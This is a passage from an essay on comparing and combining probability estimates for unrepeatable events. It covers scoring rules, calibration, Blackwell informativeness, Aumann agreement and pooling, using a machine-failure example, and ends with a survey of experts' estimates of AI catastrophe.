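The term p(1 − p) is the expected score of the savant, MacKay's name for an imaginary forecaster who always knows the true probability. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for lack of skill. The last term is luck, which averages zero over many questions but can be large on any one.

Suppose every true probability is 50%. The savant always says 50%, while another forecaster is always ten points off, saying 40% or 60%. On a single question, the savant scores 0.25 whatever happens, and the other forecaster scores 0.16 or 0.36. Lower scores are better, so the other forecaster beats the savant half the time. Being ten points off adds an average of 0.01 per question to the forecaster's score, but luck typically moves the score on a question by 0.1. MacKay finds that luck puts this forecaster ahead of the savant about 16% of the time after 100 questions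 and about 2% after 400.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, but as *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) explains, the savant's term is the same for all contestants, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. In the long run, the difference between two scores therefore shows which forecaster is better and by how much, but not how good either of them is. MacKay's rule of thumb is that if two people's forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, a gap of more than 0.02 between their average scores over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. He won the department's 2010 World Cup tournament, over 64 matches, by 0.002 against a runner-up who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that his win was probably luck.

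The same method applies to Ann and Ben. If the chance of failure is 25%, Ben's expected score is better than Ann's by 0.019, but luck typically moves the difference between their scores on one machine by 0.18. They would have to give these estimates for about 88 such machines before Ben's expected lead was as large as the typical effect of luck.

Winning a forecasting tournament is weaker evidence of accuracy when there are more contestants. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, considers tournaments with about 100 questions, scored so that the more accurate of any two contestants will probably do better. His simulations, which use a model he calls somewhat plausible, show that the winner of a large tournament is not likely to be one of the most accurate forecasters when the field includes some very accurate ones. In other cases too, the winner is less likely to be among the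 best few than people would expect.

A rough calculation with MacKay's numbers shows how the best forecaster in a field can lose. Suppose the savant plays 100 questions against twenty people who are each ten points off, in directions that vary randomly between people. Each has a 16% chance of beating the savant, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.84^20, or about 3%, so the savant will almost certainly lose.

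Luck matters even more when there is only one question. The winner is whoever gave the most extreme number in the right direction, so Carla wins if the machine fails, and someone who dismissed the possibility of failure wins if it doesn't. Such a contest also discourages honesty. MacKay points out that a prize for finishing first is not a proper reward, even if the scores behind it are proper, because contestants then care about winning and not about their average score. Suppose Ben wants only to beat Ann's 10%. If he announces his real credence of 31%, he has a 31% chance of winning by his own estimate, but announcing 9% raises that chance to 69%.

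### Two models that cannot go on disagreeing

Insurers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to estimate the probability of events that can happen only once, such as a particular patient's death within the next year. Two models may be equally accurate overall and still give very different probabilities for the same patient. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) proves that such disagreements can't persist across many cases if the models' users accept the same data and are willing to correct their models.

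Suppose two models give failure probabilities for 10,000 machines and differ by more than ten percentage points on 2,000 of them. Engineers sort these 2,000 machines by which model gives the higher probability. For 1,200 of them, model F gives 30% and model G gives 15%. Of these 1,200 machines, 14% failed. This shows that model F is wrong about the group, so the engineers lower its predictions there by 16 points. The correction reduces F's average Brier score over all 10,000 machines by 0.12 × 0.16², or about 0.003. The engineers then do the same for the other 800 machines.

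The proof shows that this always works. Let α be the share of cases on which the models differ by more than ε. Sorting these cases by which model is higher gives two groups, and at least one of them contains α/2 of all cases or more. On that group, the models' average predictions are more than ε apart, so the observed rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them. Shifting that model's predictions by the size of its error improves its Brier score by the share of cases in the group times the error squared, which is at least

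(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

The engineers repeat these steps as long as the models still differ by more than ε on at least α of the cases. Each round improves one model by at least a fixed amount, and a Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. (The published procedure rounds its corrections, so it guarantees only half this improvement per round.)

The argument needs a population because it compares predictions with an observed rate. With 1,200 machines, chance variation in the rate is only about one percentage point, so a 16-point error is unmistakable. With one machine, the observed rate is either 0% or 100%, far from both models' predictions. A failure would favour the model that gave it the higher probability by 2 to 1, and no failure would favour the other model by about 1.2 to 1. The data must also be new, because a model may overfit the cases used to build it. The amount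 of data required does not depend on how complicated the models are, but halving the share of cases on which they may still disagree takes roughly eight times as much.

Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. Every day might have a 50% probability of rain, or God might have chosen half of all days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. No record of past weather could distinguish the two, and two forecasters who both said 50% every day would have nothing to correct. But if a third forecaster predicted rain more accurately on new days, the first two would have to admit that their model could be improved.

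The corrected models can also still disagree about some individuals. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people for whom this happens. They say they can tell him nothing about his true probability. They can promise only that there are few people like him, so it is practical for an institution to refer such cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. An AI catastrophe would be a case like Kasey's. Two experts could apply the procedure to a long list of predictions about AI and agree on nearly all of them, while one still gave 1% for a catastrophe and the other 10%.

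### Judging the method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that people should use a set of events to evaluate the method behind a probability. He defines a prediction method as one that selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they had classified her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Doctors who selected other features might have given her another number. Höltgen thinks it was right to interpret the 87% as her own risk, provided one adds that the doctors constructed this number and did not discover it in her.

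He defines calibration more broadly than usual. A set of predictions is calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. For example, failure probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for three machines are calibrated if exactly one fails. This is useful when every failure costs the same, because the owner can then work out the total bill without knowing which machines will fail.

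Höltgen uses this to explain why maximizing expected utility is often sensible. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of one unit of comfort, and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of three. Carrying it has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of rain is above 25%. If it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on, then carrying the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25% leads to a lower *actual* loss over the whole period than using any other threshold. The result does not depend on objective chances and would hold in a deterministic world.

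Calibration needs a set of days, because a single estimate such as Ann's or Ben's can't be calibrated by itself. Höltgen accepts that 60% is in some sense a better prediction than 40% if the event happens, and that a proper score can measure the difference. But he argues that such comparisons can't validate a method, and that proper scores were meant for forecasters who make repeated predictions.

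A method's past calibration is some reason to trust its next prediction. Suppose a method's predictions are 20 points too high or too low on average over a large population. Höltgen shows that the error will appear to be under five points in at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 predictions, and in at most 0.4% of samples of 500. For a sample of one, the formula's limit is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. He thinks it is too much to hope for calibration on a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, and that people facing them may be wise to be more averse to risk.

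This account explains why nobody should hire Carla as a forecaster, even if the machine fails. She picked a prior for no reason, a method that would do badly on almost any set of machines. But Höltgen acknowledges that calibration alone does not identify good methods. Someone who forecasts the average rate of rain every day is calibrated over the year, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. His account is also less useful when a method is as new as the event. He says the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. People who care about a single catastrophe have no such set, and an expert may have used her method of estimating its probability only once.

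Höltgen had presented much of this view in *Practical foundations for probability* (2024), where he claimed that it arguably made other interpretations of probability obsolete. In the later paper he puts more weight on what his view shares with them. He notes that his predictors resemble the relations described by Keynes and Carnap, since they also assign a number to an event given a description of the situation. Unlike Keynes's relations, they are human constructions, and two of them can give different numbers for the same description.

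### Scoring one credence directly

Many philosophers think a single credence can be accurate or inaccurate, whatever method produced it. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) defends a version of this view that does not begin with numerical scores. She proposes that credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses. A guess is a forced choice between two propositions, made with the sole aim of choosing a true one. The person guessing may choose whichever proposition they are more confident in. The guess counts for or against their accuracy only if exactly one of the propositions is true.

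If Ann and Ben have to choose between "the machine will fail" and "the machine won't fail", both guess that it won't, because both put failure below 50%. Their guesses differ if the choice is instead between "the machine will fail" and "this coin will land heads", and both know that the coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Ann then guesses heads and Ben guesses failure. Only Ben's guess is true if the machine fails and the coin lands tails, and only Ann's is true if the machine works and the coin lands heads.

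Horowitz reports a proof by Gabrielle Kerbel that a person with a higher credence in a truth can expect to guess better over coins with every possible weighting. If all weightings are equally common, Ann and Ben guess differently on 21% of coins, those whose chance of heads is between 10% and 31%. If the machine fails, Ben has the advantage on these coins except when they land heads, so he makes 16.5 more true guesses than Ann per hundred coins overall. If the machine works, Ann makes 4.2 more per hundred. These differences are exactly half the gaps between their Brier scores, so the Brier score can be read as a count of true guesses.

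The account has some odd consequences. Horowitz imagines Tim and Jim, who have credences only about rain. Tim gives rain 80% and Jim gives it 60%. If it rains, Tim seems to have been more accurate, but the account rates them equally, because the only question either can answer is whether it will rain, and both guess that it will. Another character, Very Lucky Matthew, is often less than certain of truths, but he always happens to be more confident of each truth than of any falsehood, so he guesses as well as someone omniscient.

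Horowitz's solution is to consider credences apart from the people who hold them. When paired with any possible credence in a falsehood, an 80% credence in a truth licenses at least as many true guesses as a 60% credence would, and sometimes more. She compares this to money, since two dollars are worth more than one even if the vending machine has only one bottle of Coke left.

Horowitz's account supports the ranking at the start of this section, but she and Höltgen mostly answer different questions. Horowitz explains what it means for Ben's 31% to be more accurate than Ann's 10% if the machine fails. Höltgen asks whether this accuracy gives anyone a reason to trust Ben next time. The case of Very Lucky Matthew shows that credences can be accurate without giving such a reason, since his credences license only true guesses whenever a true guess is available, but they may be due to luck alone.

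### Does the choice of score assume the answer?

Philosophers also use scoring rules to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives failure 31% and success 80%, which add up to 111%. Lowering both by 5.5 points gives 25.5% and 74.5%. The sum of the squared errors for the two propositions then falls from 1.116 to 1.110 if the machine fails, and from 0.136 to 0.130 if it works, so the new credences are more accurate either way. For any credences that break the rule of addition, there are others with a better Brier score whichever outcome occurs.

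In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton objects that this result comes from the choice of score and depends very little on the idea of accuracy. The Brier score squares each error, and the proof fails if the exponent is 2.01 or 1.99 instead of 2. Norton also points out that people whose credences aren't probabilities can improve their expected Brier score by misreporting them. Someone with credences of 31% and 80%, using these as weights, gets the best expected score by announcing 28% and 72%. The score therefore already favours probabilities, and Norton argues that replacing it with the requirement that scores be strictly proper builds in the same preference. In *Why Not Bayes*, a draft chapter of the same book, he argues more generally that the premises of a valid proof must be at least as strong as its conclusion, so any proof that credences have to be probabilities must already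 assume this in some form.

The general argument proves less than it seems to. Every valid proof has premises at least as strong as its conclusion, and people still learn from proofs whose premises are easier to accept than the conclusion. Norton's detailed criticism of the scores is more damaging, because a defender of the scores has to explain why accuracy requires squared errors, or at least a strictly proper score, without appealing to the laws of probability.

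The objection doesn't affect the comparison between Ann and Ben. Norton considers scoring rules harmless when everyone already assumes that the credences are probabilities, as Brier did with weather forecasts. The ranking for a single yes-or-no event also stays the same if the exponent changes, since the smaller error is still smaller when both errors are raised to the power 2.01.

Over many events, the choice of score can determine which forecaster is judged more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 events, another gives 3% to each, and one event happens. The first has the better (lower) total Brier score, 0.998 against 1.030, but the second has the better total logarithmic score, 6.5 against 7.0. Both scores are strictly proper. The results differ because the logarithmic score penalizes a very low probability for something that happened more heavily than the Brier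 score does. Strict propriety doesn't determine how serious that mistake is, so anyone comparing forecasters of rare disasters has to decide.

Norton argues more broadly that no single system of inductive reasoning works everywhere, and that people may use probabilities only where background facts justify them. He criticizes the doomsday argument, whose only evidence is how long the world has lasted so far. The argument assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the world's total lifespan. Its conclusion is that an end now is ten times as probable as an end when the world is ten times its present age. Norton thinks such thin evidence can't support so strong a conclusion. If he is right, some of the numbers people give for unrepeatable events have no justification. Scoring them afterwards would not reveal this, because an unjustified number may well get the best score,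 as Carla's 97% will if the machine fails.

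## How can two estimates be compared when each expert knows something the other does not?

Ann and Ben share a prior, and Ben has all of Ann's evidence and more, so by Good's theorem Ann should prefer his estimate to her own. But suppose Ann was inspecting the motor while Ben ran his test. Each then has evidence the other lacks, and it is no longer obvious who is better informed. Counting facts doesn't settle the question, because one fact about the motor may be more informative than ten about the paintwork.

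### Evidence that is better for every decision

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared experiments by how useful their results are for making decisions. By his definition, one experiment is more informative than another if anyone facing any decision could do at least as well with the first as with the second. He showed that this holds whenever someone could imitate the second experiment by adding random noise to the results of the first. When there are only two hypotheses, such as failure and no failure, he showed that it holds only if such imitation is possible.

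Suppose Ann's inspection finds a warning sign in 68% of machines that would fail and in 32% of machines that would not. Reversing a random fifth of Ben's test results would produce the same error rates, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Ben's test is therefore better for every decision, even though the inspection may show Ann things that the test misses. From a prior of 10%, Ann would estimate a 19% chance of failure if she found a warning sign and 5% if she did not, while Ben would estimate 31% after a positive test and 2.7% after a negative one. Under Blackwell's rule, when two experiments have two possible results each, the more informative one leads to the higher high estimate and the lower low estimate.

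So the ordering covers some cases in which neither expert has all of the other's evidence, but it is fragile. In one of Blackwell's examples with three hypotheses, an arbitrarily small change to the weaker experiment can mean that the other experiment no longer ranks above it.

DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, applied Blackwell's ordering to weather forecasters. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could imitate the second's forecasts by adding noise to the first's. The most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right, while the least refined gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. A more refined forecaster has a better expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule.

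The probabilities in these definitions can be those of an observer who is comparing the forecasters, so the definitions can apply to an unrepeatable event, for which nobody has a long series of forecasts. In *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, DeGroot (1987) defines an expert as someone whose estimate the observer would adopt unchanged. She would do so if she believed the expert had all her relevant information and would process it as she would. She can then compare two experts before either has spoken, by considering how probable she finds each estimate they might give. According to DeGroot, the best experts are those whose estimates she is least able to predict. This agrees with the earlier result that Ben's expected gain in accuracy equals the variance of his possible estimates.

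### Two experts with no ranking

Refinement doesn't rank every pair of calibrated experts. Suppose a different machine has a prior probability of failure of 50%. Expert A can recognize a safety feature that half of all sound machines have and no faulty machine has. If she finds it, she says 0%, and otherwise she says 67%. Expert B can recognize a crack that half of all faulty machines have and no sound machine has. If he finds it, he says 100%, and otherwise he says 33%.

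Each expert has a one-in-four chance of being certain and a three-in-four chance of being unsure. Both are calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.75 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.167. B's high estimate is higher than A's, and A's low estimate is lower than B's, so neither expert is more refined than the other.

Suppose the engineers can take precautions that would prevent all the damage. A missed failure means a loss of 0.8 units, and a false alarm means a loss of 0.2. If A says 0%, they do nothing and lose nothing. If she says 67%, they take precautions, which are needless one time in three, so their overall expected loss is 0.75 × 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.05. Even when B says 33%, the expected loss is 0.27 from doing nothing and 0.13 from taking precautions, so they should take precautions whatever he says. Their expected loss is then 0.10, the same as if they had never asked him. If the two losses are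 swapped, B's estimates become useful instead of A's.

| | No expert | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, miss 0.8 and false alarm 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss, miss 0.2 and false alarm 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.125 |

A is the better guide whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, and B is the better guide whenever a false alarm is worse. Their Brier scores are equal because that score, in effect, averages over decisions that give the two errors every possible relative weight, so the two advantages cancel out. Other proper scores favour one of the experts. On the score for earthquake forecasters that MacKay describes, A's expected penalty is 0.70 and B's is 0.77, and a mirror image of that score would favour B. Pruss (2025), in *And one more post on comparing experiments*, explains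 that scores and practical decisions behave alike here because every proper scoring rule corresponds to a decision problem, and vice versa.

In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) measure the largest advantage one predictor can have over another in any decision with payoffs on a fixed scale. By their formula, A's largest advantage over B is 0.167, as is B's over A, and each occurs when one kind of mistake is twice as bad as the other. Their measure also applies to predictors that aren't calibrated. A slightly miscalibrated forecaster who is nearly always right can be more useful for every decision than a calibrated one who always gives the base rate.

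### The same numbers from different evidence

Someone who hears both A and B has a better expected Brier score than someone who hears only one of them. DeGroot emphasizes that a second expert can be worth hearing even if the first is more refined, because refinement depends on each expert's forecasts taken separately, while the value of adding the second depends on how the two sets of forecasts are related. The less informed expert adds nothing if the other already has all of the same evidence, but in other cases can greatly improve the score.

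In DeGroot's example, two calibrated experts each say either 25% or 75%, and the event is certain if their numbers match and impossible if they differ. Two switches could produce this pattern. Suppose each switch has an independent 75% chance of being on, and a machine fails if and only if both are in the same position. Each expert sees only one switch, and they see different ones. An expert whose switch is on says 75%, and an expert whose switch is off says 25%. If both say 25%, both switches are off and the machine is certain to fail.

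Ben's original test shows the same thing with more ordinary evidence. Suppose two experts start from 10% and each reports 31%. If both saw the same positive result, their joint evidence supports 31%. If they ran separate tests that err independently, the two positive results together change the odds of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. The reports are identical in both cases, so a listener can't combine them without knowing whether they rest on the same result.

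If one test was positive and the other negative, the experts report 31% and 2.7%. The two results cancel out, as they would if Ben had run both tests himself, so the joint evidence supports 10%. Averaging the reports would give 17%.

A listener who doesn't know whether the experts shared a test can still calculate a probability. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely to have used one test or two. The probability that both report 31% is 0.26 if they shared a test and 0.10 if they didn't, so their agreement is evidence that they shared one. Weighing both possibilities, she should give failure a probability of 40%.

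### Can people with the same prior agree to disagree?

Ann and Ben might instead tell each other their estimates and see whether they still disagree. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

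The proof is short. Let M be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Ben, and let her estimate be a and his be b. Ann might have received any of several bodies of evidence compatible with M. Since her estimate is common knowledge, it would have been a in every one of these cases. The probability of failure given M is the average of her estimates across the cases, weighted by the prior, so

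P(failure | M) = a

The same argument for Ben gives P(failure | M) = b. Therefore a = b.

If Ann and Ben have run independent tests and announce 31% and 2.7%, each can work out the other's test result from the estimate, and both move to 10%. If both announce 31%, both move to 64%. In a passage from *Are Disagreements Honest?* quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

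The summary is useful only to someone who knows how to interpret it. Ann can infer Ben's result from his 31% because she knows his prior, his test's error rates, and that he wasn't looking at her test. Aumann's proof requires common knowledge that the two people share a prior and update it by Bayes' rule, that they learn only truths, and that each knows exactly what they have learned. Ben's glance at the dial violates the last condition because he couldn't tell precisely what he had seen.

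Later versions of the theorem relax some of these conditions. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes one line of work that replaces knowledge with belief of at least degree p. With approximate common knowledge, the two estimates can differ, but *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a limit on how far apart they can be. In *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) derive a version without the traditional common prior. They begin with a family of probabilities, each conditional on some event, an approach that resembles Keynes's theory.

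Two people with a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a limited number of messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the number they need to agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, grows no faster than 1/(δε²). This limit doesn't depend on how many possibilities they have to consider. Halving the permitted gap therefore takes at most about four times as many messages. But the same paper calls a common prior unlikely even between two humans. Without one, conversation may achieve nothing, as with Ben and Carla, who have already seen the same test.

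Experts can also agree while leaving information unused. Suppose each of the two switches is equally likely to be on or off. Each expert then gives a 50% chance of failure whatever she sees. They agree, and their estimates can be common knowledge, even though their combined evidence settles whether the machine will fail. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves that, under a "weak learning" condition, people with a common prior who reach agreement will be as accurate as the best model, within certain classes, that uses both people's information. The two switches must violate this condition, because the experts stay at 50% while a model that could see both switches would never be wrong.

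### Combining the numbers

An engineer who can't question the experts may have to combine their estimates with a formula, a method statisticians call pooling. Linear pooling averages their probabilities, sometimes giving one expert more weight. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, trace it to Bruno de Finetti in 1954 and the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which for two equally weighted experts means taking the square root of the product of their odds. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the two experts' odds and divides by the prior odds, so the prior counts only once.

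The table compares the three rules, with equal weights and a prior of 10%.

| What the experts saw | Reports | Joint evidence supports | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same positive test | 31%, 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 64% |
| Two independent positive tests | 31%, 31% | 64% | 31% | 31% | 64% |
| One positive and one negative test | 31%, 2.7% | 10% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
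| A positive test and nothing | 31%, 10% | 31% | 20% | 18% | 31% |

An expert's log odds are the log odds of the prior plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each independent piece of evidence. Geometric pooling correctly counts the prior and any shared evidence once, but it gives only half weight to evidence that one expert has alone. It still gives the correct result in the third row because the two tests are equally strong and point in opposite directions. Multiplicative pooling gives each expert's private evidence full weight but counts shared evidence twice.

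A listener who knew exactly what the experts shared could correct for this. If their private evidence is independent, then

joint odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) ÷ odds on the shared evidence

Suppose both experts saw one positive test together, and each then ran another that was also positive. Both report 64%, or odds of 16 to 9. The shared test alone supports odds of 4 to 9. Multiplying the experts' odds together and dividing by the shared odds gives 64 to 9, or 88%, which is the correct joint estimate. Multiplicative pooling divides by the prior odds of 1 to 9 instead, so it counts the shared test twice and gives 97%. The error grows with the number of experts. Ten reviewers of Carlsmith's report on AI gave their own estimates, and multiplying those together would count his arguments many times.

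Linear pooling, which here means averaging the two experts' numbers, is right for someone who thinks each number has an even chance of being what the joint evidence supports. That would be an odd view of two independent tests, because their joint evidence usually supports neither number. DeGroot and Fienberg also point out that the average of two calibrated forecasters may not be calibrated. If an event happens 10% of the time, a forecaster who always correctly says 0% or 100% is calibrated, and so is one who always says 10%. But their average is 5% whenever the event doesn't happen and 55% whenever it does.

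Averaging does have an advantage that requires no assumptions about the evidence. If x and y are the two estimates and o is the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, then

((x + y)/2 − o)² = ½(x − o)² + ½(y − o)² − ¼(x − y)²

Whether or not the event happens, the average therefore has a better Brier score than the expected score from picking one of the two experts at random. For reports of 31% and 2.7%, the improvement is about 0.02. This result is unusual because it concerns actual accuracy and holds for an unrepeatable event. The average still can't do better than the expert who turns out to be closer, and it may be far from the probability that the experts' combined evidence supports.

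### Keeping both numbers

Some philosophers would rather not combine the numbers. Elkin and Wheeler argue that when peers (people with the same evidence and equal ability) disagree, they should adopt a set of probabilities containing everyone's. In their example, one meteorologist gives rain a 40% chance and another gives it 55%. Both should then be willing to pay at most 40 cents for a bet that returns one euro if it rains, and to sell the same bet for no less than 55 cents.

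Elkin and Wheeler think averaging destroys things the peers agree on. The meteorologists also disagree about a biased coin. The first gives heads a 20% probability and the second gives it 60%, but both think the coin is irrelevant to the rain. Averaging their probabilities for every combination of coin and weather gives a 20.5% probability of rain and heads together, and a 40% probability of heads. So the averaged probability of rain is 51% if the coin lands heads and 45% if it lands tails. The peers would then have to pay to learn how the coin landed in order to forecast the weather, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd. A set containing only the two original opinions avoids this, because the coin is irrelevant to rain in both.

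The result isn't always absurd. If the listener thinks one meteorologist is simply the better judge but doesn't know which, heads is some evidence for the second, who gave heads three times the probability that the first did. She then has a reason to move towards the second's forecast of rain. Elkin and Wheeler accept similar reasoning in an example where two people discover that they have opposite beliefs about two urns they know have the same contents. A ball drawn from one urn then becomes relevant to the other.

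Elkin and Wheeler also hold that a reasonable response to peers should stay within the range of the peers' opinions. David Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is correct and becomes more confident when a colleague says 96%. Elkin and Wheeler call that increase unreasonable. But two people who work from the same chart can make independent mistakes, so the colleague's calculation may be a useful check on the doctor's. When the evidence differs, the rule is clearly too strict, since two reports of 31% can properly lead to 64%, while a set of those two reports would contain only 31%.

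DeGroot thought that replacing one number that is hard to specify with two precise numbers was "a step in the wrong direction". Elkin and Wheeler could answer that a person's highest buying price and lowest selling price are both definite, whether or not they are equal. A more practical difficulty is that a set of probabilities may not determine what to do. The engineers' £15,000 shield is worth building if the probability of failure is above 15%. If the set contains 2.7% and 31%, they need a further rule to decide.

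### Exchange evidence, defer or pool?

Relationalists and defenders of a common target can agree about most of this. Keynes could treat each expert's report as a further premise. An engineer's evidence would then include the fact that two experts said 31%, along with whatever she knows about how they reached that figure, and it might support 31%, 40% or 64%. For Bradley, the target is what a perfect reasoner would believe, and that reasoner would already know the results of both experts' tests. On either view, the experts should first exchange evidence, because nobody can tell from the estimates alone which evidence they share.

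Experts who can't list everything they know can at least report how much each main piece of evidence changed their estimates and where it came from. If the pieces are independent, listeners can then count each shared piece once and multiply the likelihood ratios for the rest. They can also separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about priors, which they couldn't do from the final estimates alone.

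Deferring to one expert makes sense if she has all the evidence that the other has and the listener would have started from the same prior. When each expert has evidence the other lacks, the choice between them may depend on the decision. If only one can be consulted, an engineer who fears a missed failure more than a false alarm should consult A, and a colleague with the opposite concern should consult B. They can choose differently without either being mistaken about which expert is better informed.

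Pooling is useful when the experts can't or won't explain their estimates, and the two sides justify it differently. Someone who takes the outcome as the target can recommend the average because its Brier score is always better than the expected score from picking one of the experts at random. A relationalist wants to know what probability the reports support, and so will choose multiplicative pooling if the experts' evidence is independent and something closer to an average if they mostly share the same evidence.

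The advice differs most when the experts have shared everything they know and still disagree, as Ben and Carla do. Anyone who believes in a single correct probability, as Keynes did for any given evidence, can tell each of them to consider whether they are the one who is mistaken. A permissivist who also rejects chances can say that neither has to change their estimate. An engineer who has to decide about the shield still needs a prior of her own, and she can't get it from what Ben and Carla know about the machine.

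## What lies behind experts' different estimates of an AI catastrophe?

Experts on AI disagree even more widely than Ann, Ben and Carla do about their machine, and it is harder to tell why. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the popular name for such an estimate, lists figures from prominent researchers on AI or its risks: 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. An estimate of exactly 0% would be strange, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio, so odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, describes LeCun's figure as effectively zero, which allows for a small probability that evidence could raise.

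The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a better sample than five famous people, though it is now old. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. They included specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

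These medians differ by a factor of eight, but the estimates within each group differ by much more. The highest estimate among the 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. Of the 29 AI experts, 27 gave estimates ranging from about one in a thousand to near certainty, and the other two gave far lower ones.

The very small estimates probably mean little. When the organisers asked members of the public for the percentage chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 30 million. People whose answers change by a factor of more than a million with the form of the question had no settled estimate. Experts may be steadier, but probably no one can tell a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction from a one-in-a-trillion one.

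In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, this was the third of four rounds between 2016 and 2024. Also in 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, studied 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

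| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| April–May 2023 | Sceptical group | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| April–May 2023 | Concerned group | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
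| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

People gave the 2022 and 2023 estimates before they had seen most of today's AI systems. The rows also don't show a trend, because each covers a different event and a different group of people.

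### Which catastrophe, and by when?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Surveys define their events more carefully, but not in the same way. In the 2022 tournament, extinction meant a population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Rosenberg and colleagues also counted an unrecoverable collapse, in which, for at least a million years, the population stays under one million or the world economy stays under $1 trillion a year. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines would be neither extinction nor such a collapse, but it would count as a catastrophe under Carlsmith's definition, which was about permanent disempowerment.

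Two people could therefore agree about everything and still report very different numbers. One reader who commented on the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as probable as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. If that reader gives 4% to extinction and a colleague gives 20% to extremely bad outcomes, they may not disagree. A relationalist would say that their numbers relate different propositions to the evidence, and someone who believes in a common target would also see no dispute, because the numbers have different targets.

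The choice of event can change which group looks more worried. On the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% probability that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median superforecaster gave 70%. The 2022 participants were different people, so the comparison with them is loose, but it suggests that superforecasters' low estimates for extinction don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

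The gap between the groups also depends on the date. In the tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of AI-caused extinction at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about eight times theirs for 2100, while the difference grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. Whether the groups disagree more about the near future or the distant one therefore depends on whether their estimates are compared by ratio or by difference.

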